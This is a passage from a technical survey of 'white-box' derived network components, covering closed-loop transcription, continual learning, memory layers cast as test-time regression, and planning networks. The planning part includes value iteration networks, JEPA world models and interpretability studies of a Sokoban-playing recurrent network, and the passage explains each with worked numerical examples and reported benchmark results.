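The last property applies only to the codes, so the decoded data can still be wrong. For example, suppose one class lies on the first axis of three-dimensional space and another on the second. The encoder keeps the first two coordinates, and the decoder returns them and repeats the first as the third. The point (1, 0, 0) then comes back as (1, 0, 1). Both points have the same code because the encoder ignores the third coordinate, so the encoder and decoder still satisfy the theorem.

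The opposing encoder was supposed to prevent this failure, but fails to because the decoder moves second in the game. Whatever the encoder is, a suitable decoder can reduce the error around the loop to zero, so the encoder gains nothing by keeping the third coordinate. Pai and colleagues prove that the equilibrium encoder simply maximises the first term, as it would without a decoder.

Dai and colleagues wrote the game in the opposite order, with the decoder first. An encoder chosen second could expose the false third coordinate, but then the decoder would have to be chosen before anyone knew which codes it must decode. In practice, training alternates between the two networks, so neither order describes it exactly. An opposing encoder may well help while the decoder is still imperfect, but the theorem is about the end point, so it doesn't establish this.

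For curved data, which include most images, the result remains unproved. Pai and colleagues prove a theorem for general functions, but it assumes that the decoder can do equally well against every encoder, and it doesn't show that gradient steps will find the solution. In their experiments, the method clearly separated the classes in 1,500 artificial points from three linear subspaces, even with some noise. On MNIST, with the encoder and decoder still restricted to matrices, they report only partial success, and the separation between digits was faint.

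### Results when all classes are available

Dai and colleagues used ordinary neural networks for both parts. After training with class labels, they classified test images by the closest subspace, as in ReduNet, and reached 98.3% accuracy on MNIST and about 80.7% on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 reached 94.0% on CIFAR-10 with rate reduction alone, but the networks differ, so the gap only roughly indicates how much accuracy drops when the codes must be decodable.

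The decoded images compared better with those of other methods. Dai and colleagues measured their quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. On CIFAR-10, with the same networks for every method, a GAN scored 26.1 and a GAN combined with an autoencoder scored 43.3. Closed-loop transcription scored 23.9 with separate classes and 19.6 with all the images as one group.

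The rate reduction objective itself seems to contribute. When Dai and colleagues replaced it with cross-entropy in the same loop, training worked on MNIST but failed in all 24 runs on CIFAR-10. They tried only one cross-entropy formulation, so a better one might have succeeded.

The codes also have a usable structure. In a model of celebrity portraits, moving a code along one direction added a hat, and moving it along two others changed the hair colour or added glasses. The researchers picked these three directions by hand from 128, so the example doesn't show that most directions have a clear meaning.

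Training needs large batches because the method uses the images in each batch to estimate how the codes are spread. On ten classes from ImageNet, training with batches of 400 images failed at every network width Dai and colleagues tried, and the widest network needed batches of at least 1,600.

### Learning new classes without the old images

Neural networks often forget old knowledge when they learn something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new class changes weights that the old classes also depend on, and without old examples in the training data, nothing counteracts the damage. Many remedies keep some of the old images or add new parts to the network for each new task.

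Tong and colleagues instead play the same game with an added constraint on the old codes. After the network learns a class, they find the main directions in which its codes vary and record the mean and covariance of the codes nearest to each direction. They then discard the images. When the next class arrives, they draw sample codes $Z_{old}$ from these records, decode them, encode the results and require that

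$$\Delta R(Z_{old},\hat Z_{old}) = 0$$

In practice this is a penalty term, which training reduces along with the rest of the objective. The encoder and decoder still have opposing objectives on the new class, but training adjusts both to preserve the old codes.

The experiments used small convolutional networks. Each network learned the classes in several steps and then took a test on all of them:

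| Dataset | Classes | Steps | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 10 | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5 | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 | 37.8% |

On 50 classes from ImageNet, accuracy averaged over five steps was 45.8%, versus 35.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. These were good results for systems that store no old images and don't grow.

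The constraint prevents forgetting. When the network learned CIFAR-10 in five steps, removing the constraint lowered final accuracy from 62.7% to 22.3%. Each step adds two of the ten classes, so a network that recognised the last two perfectly and had forgotten the rest would score 20%.

Some forgetting remains. The same kind of network reached 65.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it learned all ten classes together, and 59.9% when it learned them in ten steps. Most of the gap to a good classifier therefore comes from the small network and the method itself rather than from learning in steps.

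Tong and colleagues could undo the remaining loss by showing the network all the classes again, one at a time. After eight such reviews, accuracy was 65.8%. The network did not receive the class labels during the reviews, but someone still had to supply the old images and sort them by class.

One reason for the remaining loss may be that the constraint only checks whether an old code survives decoding and encoding. It can't check whether a real photograph of a ship still receives its old code, because the photographs are gone. If the decoder's ships slowly change and the encoder changes with them, the constraint is still satisfied while the memory drifts away from real ships.

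The method also keeps part of its memory outside the weights. With the CIFAR-10 settings, storing every covariance in full takes about a million numbers, roughly half the number of parameters in the network.

### How much of this memory is derived

The objective extends naturally from the feedforward case. It uses rate reduction to separate the classes, measure the error around the loop and protect the old codes, so each term has a stated purpose. Training optimises these terms directly, and in this respect closed-loop transcription is closer to its theory than CRATE, which was derived from one objective and trained on another.

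The form of the networks does not follow from the objective. Dai and colleagues took standard designs from work on GANs, and they say it is unclear how the construction of ReduNet could extend to a closed loop. The derivation therefore explains why there is an encoder and a decoder and why the encoder runs twice, but it does not explain their individual layers. An incremental version of ReduNet adds new parts for each task. In Tong and colleagues' comparison, it reached 53.9% on CIFAR-10 in five steps, nearly nine points below the ordinary networks in the closed loop.

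It may be possible to combine the two. *Closed-Loop Transcription via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, a 2023 paper by Dai and colleagues, builds the encoder by unrolling a sparse coding algorithm and trains it in the loop on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues' derived decoder for CRATE is another candidate. Even if the two were combined, the gap between a derived layer and a trained one would remain, as it does for CRATE.

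The objective also does not determine what to store or forget. People decide how many directions to record for each class, how strongly to protect old codes, when one task ends and the next begins, and when to review. Some of these choices hardly matter within a reasonable range. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy stayed between 71.3% and 72.8% when the number of directions and samples varied. But the method protects every old class in the same way, whether or not anyone will need it again. A system with limited capacity would eventually have to discard some memories, and rate reduction does not measure which ones are useful.

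There is little evidence at larger scale. In their 2026 textbook, Buchanan and colleagues still illustrate the closed loop mainly with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ten classes from ImageNet. They also describe an open-loop alternative for generating images, which trains the encoder first, freezes it and then fits a decoder by comparing the reconstructed images with the originals. This abandons both the game between encoder and decoder and the principle that a system should measure errors only in its own codes.

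Developers of the large language models in use in 2025 and 2026 generally keep a released model's weights fixed and supply new information through its input, for example from a web search or from notes saved during earlier conversations. When they change the weights, they train further on data they have chosen, test the result and release it as a new version. They can usually mix old training data with the new, a simple protection against forgetting that Tong and colleagues deliberately rule out. Their restriction makes more sense for a robot with little storage, or where privacy rules forbid keeping the data. Fixed weights also ensure that people use the same model the developer tested, an advantage that continuous learning would lose.

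## Memory of the current sequence as regression

A language model with fixed weights can still use what it has just read. If a contract defines "the Supplier" as a particular company on page one, the model can name that company on page forty. This requires a memory of the current sequence, which starts empty with each new text.

An ordinary transformer keeps the key and value of every earlier token and compares each new query with all the keys, so its memory use and the computation per token grow with the length of the text. Other designs compress the earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, so they need a rule for updating it with each new token.

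Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, derive both kinds of layer from one problem. Each token supplies a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. While the network runs, the layer fits a function $m$ that should return the value when given the key:

$$m_t \approx \arg\min_m\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\gamma_i\,\|v_i - m(k_i)\|^2$$

The layer's output is $m_t(q_t)$, the fitted function applied to the current query. The fit is an ordinary regression with the tokens as data points. A designer can get different layers by changing the weights $\gamma_i$ on the pairs, the class of functions to search, or the minimisation algorithm.

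### Two values in one small memory

Suppose the values are single numbers, the keys have two entries, and $m$ is linear. The memory is then a pair of numbers, and we recall a value by taking the memory's inner product with its key. We store the value 3 under the key (1, 0), then the value 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length one, and they overlap, since their inner product is 0.6.

The cheapest method multiplies each value by its key and adds the results:

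$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

This gives (3, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8). The first key now returns 3.6 instead of 3, and the second returns 2.8 instead of 1, because each result includes 0.6 of the other value. The method is called linear attention because it is attention without the softmax. Wang, Shi and Fox derive it as one step of gradient descent on the total squared error, starting from an empty memory. Linear attention is the best linear memory only when the keys have length one and are at right angles to one another.

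The delta rule first computes what the memory already returns for the new key and then stores only the difference:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

After the first pair the memory is (3, 0), which returns 1.8 for the second key. The error is −0.8, so with $\beta_t = 1$ the update adds −0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and the memory becomes (2.52, −0.64). The second key now returns exactly 1, but the value returned for the first key drops from 3 to 2.52. The update is a gradient step on the squared error of the newest pair alone, so it can increase the error on the older one. Going through both pairs again brings the recalled values to 2.83 and 1.

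Exact least squares gives (3, −1), which returns both values correctly. When there are more pairs than entries in each key, a linear memory usually can't fit them all, and least squares minimizes the total squared error.

Many layers also multiply the old memory by a factor below one before adding the new pair, so that old material fades. Wang, Shi and Fox derive this from a regression that gives older pairs less weight, and their derivation covers Mamba-2, a well-known alternative to the transformer. However, these layers match the regression only loosely. With a factor of 0.5, simple addition gives (2.1, 0.8) and recalls 2.1 and 1.9. The exact solution to the weighted problem is still (3, −1), because it fits both pairs perfectly whatever their weights. As long as the memory can fit every pair exactly, the fading comes from the shortcut of ignoring the overlap between keys.

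### Softmax attention as regression and as retrieval

Softmax attention fits a much simpler function, a constant, but refits it for every query. It chooses the constant that best predicts the values, weighting each key-value pair by how close its key is to the query. The solution is a weighted average of the values. If the weights fall off exponentially with squared distance, and all keys and queries have length one, this average is exactly softmax attention.

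In the example, a query of (1, 0) has inner products of 1 and 0.6 with the two keys. The softmax turns these into weights of 60% and 40%, so the layer returns 2.20. Using the second key as the query returns 1.80. If the network multiplies the inner products by ten, the outputs become 2.96 and 1.04. Because the layer keeps both pairs, it can recall one more sharply without damaging the other.

Engineers had already found that rescaling queries and keys to a fixed length stabilises the training of large transformers, and the derivation gives a reason to do it. Without rescaling, a long key can receive a large weight even when it is far from the query, so ordinary attention only roughly matches the regression.

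An older account treats attention as retrieval from a Hopfield network, a type of memory that John Hopfield described in 1982. The network stores patterns and completes a partial one through updates that lower an energy function. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), Ramsauer and colleagues introduced a version with continuous values, whose update rule is softmax attention. The number of patterns it can store grows exponentially with their length, and it retrieves one in a single update with a very small error. It can also settle on an average of some or all of the patterns. The two settings in the example show the difference, since the weaker one returns values close to the overall average of 2.

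Regression and retrieval thus start from different objectives but lead to the same operation, as the derivations of CRATE did. Linear attention can also be derived in more than one way. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) point out that its update is a gradient step on the loss $-v^\top Mk$, the energy of a classical Hopfield network. Unlike the squared error, this loss has no minimum, because scaling up the memory $M$ can lower it without limit.

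### Layers designed from a regression

MesaNet solves the least-squares problem again at every token. It keeps two running sums of fixed size, one of values multiplied by keys and one of keys multiplied by keys. In the example, the first sum is (3.6, 0.8), the same result that simple addition gives. The second records how the keys overlap, and solving with it turns (3.6, 0.8) into (3, −1). A small penalty on the size of the memory's entries keeps the calculation stable. The solver normally takes 30 steps, but stopping once the error was small enough cut the average to about nine with no loss of quality.

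von Oswald and colleagues compared this layer with others inside the same surrounding network, using the same data and tuning the learning rate separately for each. The models had a billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. The scores below are average accuracies on questions whose answers stand in the text, and on reasoning tests where seeing more of the text helps:

| Layer | Recall from the text | Reasoning over longer text |
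|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| DeltaNet (delta rule) | 40.5 | 43.9 |
| MesaNet (exact least squares) | 41.8 | 45.0 |
| Transformer | 52.3 | 45.5 |
| Transformer that sees only 4 tokens | 11.9 | 31.2 |

The better fit helped a little, but the transformer still led by more than ten points on recall. MesaNet matched the transformer's average perplexity by predicting better early in a text and worse later, when its fixed-size memory has more to store. MesaNet also needs considerably more computation per token than linear attention.

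Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, replace the linear memory with a small neural network and train it while the model reads:

$$M_t = (1-f_t)\,M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad G_t = a_t\,G_{t-1} - b_t\,\nabla\ell_t(M_{t-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the squared error on the newest pair, and a large gradient means that the memory predicted the token badly. The step size is $b_t$. The term $G_t$ carries a fraction $a_t$ of earlier gradients forward, so the tokens after a surprising one also affect the memory. The factor $f_t$ controls forgetting.

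With 760 million parameters, a model that used only this memory averaged 51.5% on eight language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer. The two best versions that combined the memory with attention reached 52.5%. In the hardest version of a test of finding one fact hidden in a long text, the memory-only model succeeded 81% of the time at 16,000 tokens, while Mamba-2 and DeltaNet never succeeded. On a separate long-text test, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.6% without the forgetting term, and to 85.3% with a linear memory.

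In *It's All Connected*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) present MIRAS, a framework that makes four design choices explicit: the form of the memory, the loss, the way the memory retains old material, and the algorithm that updates it. They noticed that almost every existing layer used either the squared error or the dot-product loss, and tried others. Their layer Yaad uses a loss that grows more slowly for large errors, so one odd token disturbs the memory less. With 1.3 billion parameters, Yaad had a perplexity of 15.2 on Wikipedia text, compared with 15.5 and 15.9 for two sister designs, Moneta and Memora, and 18.5 for a transformer.

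Moneta raises each error to a power $p$. Behrouz and colleagues tried seven values of $p$ and found that $p = 3$ worked best and $p = 4$ worst. The framework gives $p$ a clear meaning, but they still had to find a good value by experiment.

The leads over transformers should be treated with some caution. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that the Titans comparisons are probably unfair because every model used the same learning rate. The MIRAS comparisons take their baseline figures from the Titans paper. Common-sense tests are also a poor measure of memory. Six of the eight tests in the Titans average belong to a group on which von Oswald and colleagues' transformer scored 51.6% when it could see the full text and 49.6% when it could see only four tokens. The hidden-fact test is more informative, and it shows large gains over other fixed-size memories.

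Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, extend the idea from layers to training. They describe an optimiser as a memory that compresses gradients, and a whole model as a set of memories that change at different speeds. In a transformer, attention takes in every new token, while the MLP blocks stop changing when training ends. They compare this to amnesia in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. Their own network, Hope, has blocks that update at a range of speeds, which would join the memory of the current text to the memory in the weights. This is an attractive way to organise the problem, but the description fits nearly any model that learns by gradient descent, so it can't explain by itself why some of these models work better than others.

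### Whether the fit explains the performance

These layers have an advantage over CRATE because the network carries out the update in its formula while it runs. A common departure from the formula comes from processing many tokens in parallel. Titans and the MIRAS layers split the text into chunks and compute every gradient in a chunk from the memory at the chunk's start. If both pairs in the worked example fell into the first chunk, the delta rule would give (3.6, 0.8), the same as simple addition.

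A layer may also carry out its update faithfully but be useful for another reason. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, examined two designs from the same family as Titans. They reversed the memory's gradient steps, so each token made the fit worse, and retrained the networks from scratch. Perplexity on text improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and accuracy on images rose from 79.3% to 79.6%.

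The language result is less damaging than it sounds because that design uses the dot-product loss. With this loss, a reversed step stores the negative of each value, and a learned matrix elsewhere in the network can restore the sign. In the worked example, the memory would be (−3.6, −0.8), which holds the same information as before.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that the layer stores and retrieves values. They replaced each token's query with its key, and performance hardly changed. A good memory, given the key it has just stored, returns the value it has just stored. In the example, the delta rule returns exactly 1 for the second key, a number the layer already had. If the layer's main function were retrieval, the substitution should have reduced performance.

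They also found that extra gradient steps at run time improved the fit but worsened the results. This may only be because the rest of the network had trained with fewer steps and adapted to them.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these layers are a learned form of linear attention that flexibly mixes information from different tokens. They prove that the update has this form whenever the last layer of the memory network is linear and has no bias. Reducing one language model all the way to standard linear attention raised its perplexity by only 0.87.

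MesaNet suggests that a good fit does matter in some designs. Its memory is linear, its loss is the squared error, and solving the regression exactly worked somewhat better than the delta rule. Using fewer solver steps made its predictions worse, especially late in a text. But the regression can't be the general reason why layers of this kind work.

### What the regression leaves to training

Given the keys, the values and the step sizes, the regression determines every number in the memory. This resembles ReduNet, whose matrices also come from a formula. But backpropagation sets the matrices that produce the keys and values, usually to improve next-token prediction. In Titans, training also determines how the step size and the rate of forgetting depend on each token. Von Oswald and colleagues explicitly say that the layer solves an optimisation problem and that ordinary training determines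 which problem it solves.

That decision greatly affects what the memory can predict. Suppose a text mentions "Inspector Varga" and later repeats the word "Inspector". To predict "Varga", the memory needs a pair with "Inspector" as the key and "Varga" as the value, so each token's key has to come from the token before it. Wang, Shi and Fox built this pairing into a single layer and tested it on a task with many such pairs. With keys of 64 numbers, linear attention recalled 64 pairs perfectly however long the text was. It failed at 128 pairs, because that many keys can't all be at right angles to each other, while exact least squares still succeeded. Both results depend on having the right pairs. Language models with fixed-size memories often include a small operation that lets keys draw on the preceding tokens, and removing it makes them much worse.

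The squared error doesn't determine what is worth storing either. It treats a comma and a telephone number alike unless learned weights distinguish them. Fitting the past perfectly can also be the wrong aim if the data change. In another of Wang, Shi and Fox's tests, the pattern in the data changed partway through. Least squares with equal weights kept making large errors because it was still fitting the old pattern, while softmax attention adapted quickly.

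This work extends the white-box method by giving an exact account of one component, the rule that updates the memory. The rest of the network is mostly conventional. MesaNet, for instance, alternates its memory layers with ordinary MLP blocks.

The account also covers only memory inside the network. An AI agent working on a long programming task may write notes to a file and read them back the next day. The file keeps the exact words, and saving it involves no regression. A rule for fitting values to keys does not describe how the agent chooses what to write down.

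## Planning as derived and as learned computation

Planning works out the consequences of actions before they are taken. Unlike recognising a photograph, it requires a transition model, which gives the next situation for each current situation and action, a scoring rule, which ranks the outcomes, and a horizon, which sets how many steps ahead the calculation runs. Navigation software, for example, uses a road map as its transition model, ranks shorter journeys higher and searches as far as the destination.

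Researchers can turn at least one standard planning algorithm into a network as directly as they can gradient descent. But networks can also learn to plan without a built-in planning algorithm, and what they learn may differ from the algorithm a researcher would have derived.

### Value iteration as a stack of layers

Imagine a corridor of five cells, A to E. A robot moves one cell left or right at a time and earns a reward of 1 for entering E, which ends the task. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount of 0.9. The value of a cell is the discounted reward the robot can collect from there if it always moves well. Value iteration finds these values by starting from zero everywhere and repeatedly computing

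$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a\big[R(s,a) + \gamma V_n(s')\big]$$

where $s$ is a cell, $a$ an action, $R$ the reward, $\gamma$ the discount and $s'$ the cell the action leads to. (If the result of an action is uncertain, the formula averages over the possible next cells.) One pass over all the cells is a sweep:

| Sweeps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
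| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each sweep is a layer that multiplies the neighbouring cells' values by 0.9, adds the rewards, and keeps the larger of the results for "left" and "right". The multiplication is a convolution, because the same weights apply at every cell, and the maximum is the non-linear function. The number of layers is the horizon. A two-layer network still assigns both moves from A a value of 0, so a robot at A has no reason to go right.

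Value iteration repeatedly substitutes its current estimates into an equation that the correct values must satisfy, rather than using gradient descent. Every sweep is guaranteed to multiply the largest error by 0.9 or less, and CRATE lacks a guarantee of this kind. In the corridor, the largest error starts at 1 and falls to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and finally 0. The objective is the discounted reward, and every operation in the layer follows from that objective and the algorithm, provided that someone supplies the transition model and the rewards.

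### Networks built around value iteration

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, used this correspondence to build a planner that learns its model and rewards. One part of the network turns a picture of a map into a reward for each cell. The planning part then repeatedly applies the same convolution and maximum, and a small final network chooses a move from the resulting values. The researchers set the number of repetitions in proportion to the size of the map so that information could travel from the goal to any other cell.

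The value iteration network learned to copy the best moves on random maps with obstacles and was then tested on new maps. On 8 × 8 maps, it reached the goal without a collision 99.6% of the time, compared with 97.9% and 97.3% for two ordinary convolutional networks. On 28 × 28 maps, it succeeded 97.0% of the time, and the others 74.2% and 76.6%. One of the ordinary networks had a slightly lower average error on single moves at that size (0.09 against 0.11), but a path fails at its first collision, and the value iteration network's mistakes tended to come where they mattered less.

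Here, a constraint from the derivation improved the results. Value iteration uses the same weights in every sweep because the map does not change while the robot plans. When Tamar and colleagues let the weights differ between sweeps, the success rate on 16 × 16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%. With a fifth of the training data, it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%. CRATE's accuracy, by contrast, mostly rose when researchers relaxed the derivation's requirements.

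As with MesaNet, training determines which problem the layer solves, and Tamar and colleagues never assumed that the learned model would match the real one. The network's convolution models movement in the same way everywhere on the map, as *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) also points out, so the transition model cannot express that a wall blocks one particular move. Training compensates by giving obstacles a strongly negative reward. The network then plans well, even though its model allows robots to move through walls at a large penalty.

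The approach also worked when the map was harder to read. Given only overhead photographs of Mars, the network found a safe route 84.8% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a planner that used a separate obstacle detector trained on labelled elevation data. In a search through the links of a children's encyclopedia, the network planned over a small graph with less than 3% of the pages. Starting from random pages, it succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries, compared with 304 for a network without planning. Planning made little difference from the home page, where the two networks succeeded on 1,030 and 1,025 of 2,000 queries, because the categories there already indicate which links to follow.

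### Planning through a learned world model

Computing a value for every cell is feasible on a small map, but a robot arm has infinitely many possible positions. An alternative is to learn a world model and use it to try out sequences of actions. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the first paper on unrolling, proposed a version of this in 2022, called the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, and a predictor computes the next list from the current one and an action. The system doesn't predict pixels, so it doesn't have to model details such as the movement of every leaf in the background.

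Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained such a model from video frames and recorded actions, without rewards. Their training objective has two terms:

$$\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\, G(Z)$$

The first term is the error in predicting the next code $z_{t+1}$. If training minimized only this error, the encoder could give every image the same code, which would make every prediction correct but the codes useless. The second term, $G$, prevents this by penalizing codes that depart from a bell-shaped spread that is even in all directions. It tests the spread along 1,024 random directions and comes from LeJEPA, a 2025 method by Randall Balestriero and LeCun.

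To plan, the system encodes the current image and an image of the goal, which a person supplies. It then looks for actions that minimise

$$\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the predicted code after $H$ steps and $z_g$ the code of the goal. The search draws many random action sequences, keeps the best, draws new ones similar to those, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first few actions and then plans again from a fresh image.

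Replanning matters because prediction errors add up. Suppose a cart has to travel 3 metres in three moves, and the learned model predicts that each move will take it 10% further than it really does. If the planner divides the distance equally and carries out the whole plan, the cart stops 27 centimetres short. If the planner instead measures the cart's position after each move and divides the remaining distance equally among the remaining moves, the cart stops 10 centimetres short with the same model.

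Maes and colleagues' model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It finished planning in under a second, 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder. On a task of pushing a block into position, its success rate was 18% higher than that of the closest earlier method that also learned everything from pixels. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions, and both DINO-WM and the earlier method were better at the simplest task, walking between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the second term forces too much spread for an environment that varies in very few ways. They also acknowledge that planning works only over short horizons.

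V-JEPA 2, a larger model of this type that Meta released in 2025, learned from internet video. It could then control a robot arm in new settings after a comparatively small addition that took actions into account. *VJEPA* (2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, notes that planners of this kind assume, without a formal guarantee, that the code contains everything needed to predict the future.

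The search minimizes a stated objective by a known procedure, so people can say what each step is for. The networks it uses, however, are conventional. The encoder is an ordinary vision transformer, and replacing it with ResNet-18 gave competitive results, which suggests that its exact architecture matters little. The objective is also less transparent than it looks. Two positions on either side of a wall may have similar codes even though the route between them is long, so a planner with a short horizon could get stuck against the wall.

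Some newer systems move part of the planning into a learned policy. *LeWAM* (2026) describes one that trains a policy and a world model together on a shared encoder. The policy can act directly or propose actions for the world model to evaluate. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) found that planning with such a model improved average performance over the policy alone, but planning was slow and still required someone to specify a goal.

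### Descending a learned energy

Planning through a world model is a case of energy-based inference, in which a network assigns a number, the energy, to each pair of an input and a candidate answer. The system then changes the answer to lower the energy, often by gradient descent. In planning, the candidate answer is a sequence of actions and the energy is the predicted distance from the goal.

Energy-based transformers, which Alexi Gladstone and colleagues introduced in 2025, use this method for ordinary prediction. The transformer scores a guess at the next word, uses the gradient of the score to improve the guess, and repeats. Gladstone and colleagues reported that extra steps at run time improved predictions on language tasks.

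This looks much like white-box derivation. In the single-variable example at the start, $F(z)$ was an energy and each layer took one step down it. But we wrote that $F$ ourselves and knew that its lowest point was the right answer. Here a large network computes the energy, and training determines which results get low energy.

Searching more plans against a learned score can even make the result worse. Suppose three plans have true scores of 2, 3 and 5, where lower is better, and a learned model estimates them at 2.1, 3.0 and 1.2. The first two estimates are close, but a planner that minimises the estimate picks the third plan, which is the worst. The more plans it examines, the more chances it has to find such an error. Knowing the purpose of every search step does not solve this problem.

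### Compression as a preparation for planning

Ma and colleagues apply their two principles to decision making. In their view, an agent that learns from the results of its actions forms a second closed loop around the one used for perception. Self-consistency now means that the agent's model predicts how the world will change and that its policy obtains as much reward as possible. They note that practitioners often settle for a model that is consistent with a single task.

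Ma and colleagues attribute the success of reinforcement learning on large problems to parsimony. The state of a video game may contain millions of numbers, yet a good policy typically needs only a few dozen or a hundred features. The best general bounds on how much experience a learner needs grow with the number of states and actions, and Go would be infeasible to learn if it required that much. Ma and colleagues conclude that learning can be efficient only because the problems have low-dimensional structure. People still choose the number of features by hand. Ma and colleagues believe that a game like the one between encoder and decoder could determine it automatically, but they do not work out how.

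The argument gives a good reason to compress a situation before planning in it, but it does not supply a planner, because nothing in it corresponds to the sweep or the search. Compression alone also does not select the information that planning needs. If the corridor wall had a flickering screen, the coding rate would assign most of the bits to the screen, although only the robot's position affects the reward. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* reports that training the encoder together with a policy removed visual features that do not affect the task. That selection depended on the robot's task, which the rate reduction objective does not include.

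### Planning that nobody designed

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained various networks on Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The best was a general recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself. It runs through its three convolutional layers three times before each move. It contains no search procedure and no part intended as a transition model.

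After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. An ordinary convolutional network solved 92%, a network built to simulate future moves 84%, and a value iteration network 56%. On medium-difficulty levels, making the trained network wait a few steps before its first move raised its success rate by about five percentage points, which suggests it may have used the extra steps to plan.

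The value iteration network's poor result reflects its assumptions more than derivation in general. The network keeps one value per cell, but a Sokoban position depends on all the boxes at once, so Guez and colleagues had to add an encoder. In an 8 × 8 area with no inner walls, four boxes and a player can be arranged in about 38 million ways, but there are only 64 cells. On plain navigation, where its assumptions hold, the same design learned fastest. After a million training steps, it solved 80% of 32 × 32 maps, compared with 30% for the general network. After ten million steps, the general network was slightly ahead, with 99% against 97%.

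Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, so their results left open whether the network planned or had only learned many good habits. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's state at each square whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes grew and changed before the player moved.

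A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. In 200 hand-made levels with a short and a long route for the player, they altered the network's internal state to represent the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the network took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for changes of similar size in random directions. For box routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

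Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on much harder levels. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing a box's planned direction changed what happened 49% of the time, or 82% if any of the three other directions counted as a success. They also explained why the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. The network's plan was worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved faster than usual during them. Six forced waiting steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. The network had apparently learned to circle because the extra time to plan was worth the lost reward.

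### Whether the learned algorithm is a textbook one

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a map of the board. In 59 of them, a high number at a square indicates how the box or player there will move, such as to the right. Convolutions extend these high numbers into paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall produces a negative number that travels back along the path and erases it. When there are two possible paths for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

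To test this account, the researchers stopped the 59 channels from carrying information from one step to the next, and the share of solved levels fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. This result strongly supports the account, because the change would probably have been harmful if the researchers had misunderstood what the weights did. They also found the main mechanisms in four other trained networks, but 21 channels in the first network remain unexplained.

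Bush and colleagues compare the procedure to bidirectional search, a textbook method that works from the start and the goal at the same time. In the corridor, an idealised version would mark A and D in its first step and B and C in its second, completing the route in two steps where value iteration needs four sweeps. But the procedure matches other textbook methods poorly. The levels that needed more thinking time were not those on which A*, a standard search algorithm, examines more positions. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also found no number that represented how good a whole plan was, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare complete plans by value.

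The trained network differs most clearly from value iteration in how it handles route length. Value iteration favors short routes because every extra step lowers the value, from 0.81 at B to 0.729 at A. The marks in the trained network do not fade with distance in this way. The network usually picks the shorter route because its marks join up first. Taufeeque and colleagues separated the two explanations by writing two unfinished routes into the network's state, one of 13 steps and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

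On ordinary levels, the race between paths and the discounted values nearly always lead to the same choice, so we can predict from the reward what the network will do, but not how it does it. A researcher who derived a planner from the same reward by dynamic programming would expect discounted values inside the network and would wrongly predict the result of the 13-step test. The test is artificial, since no real level begins with half a plan already in place, but it shows where a prediction based on the objective alone can fail.

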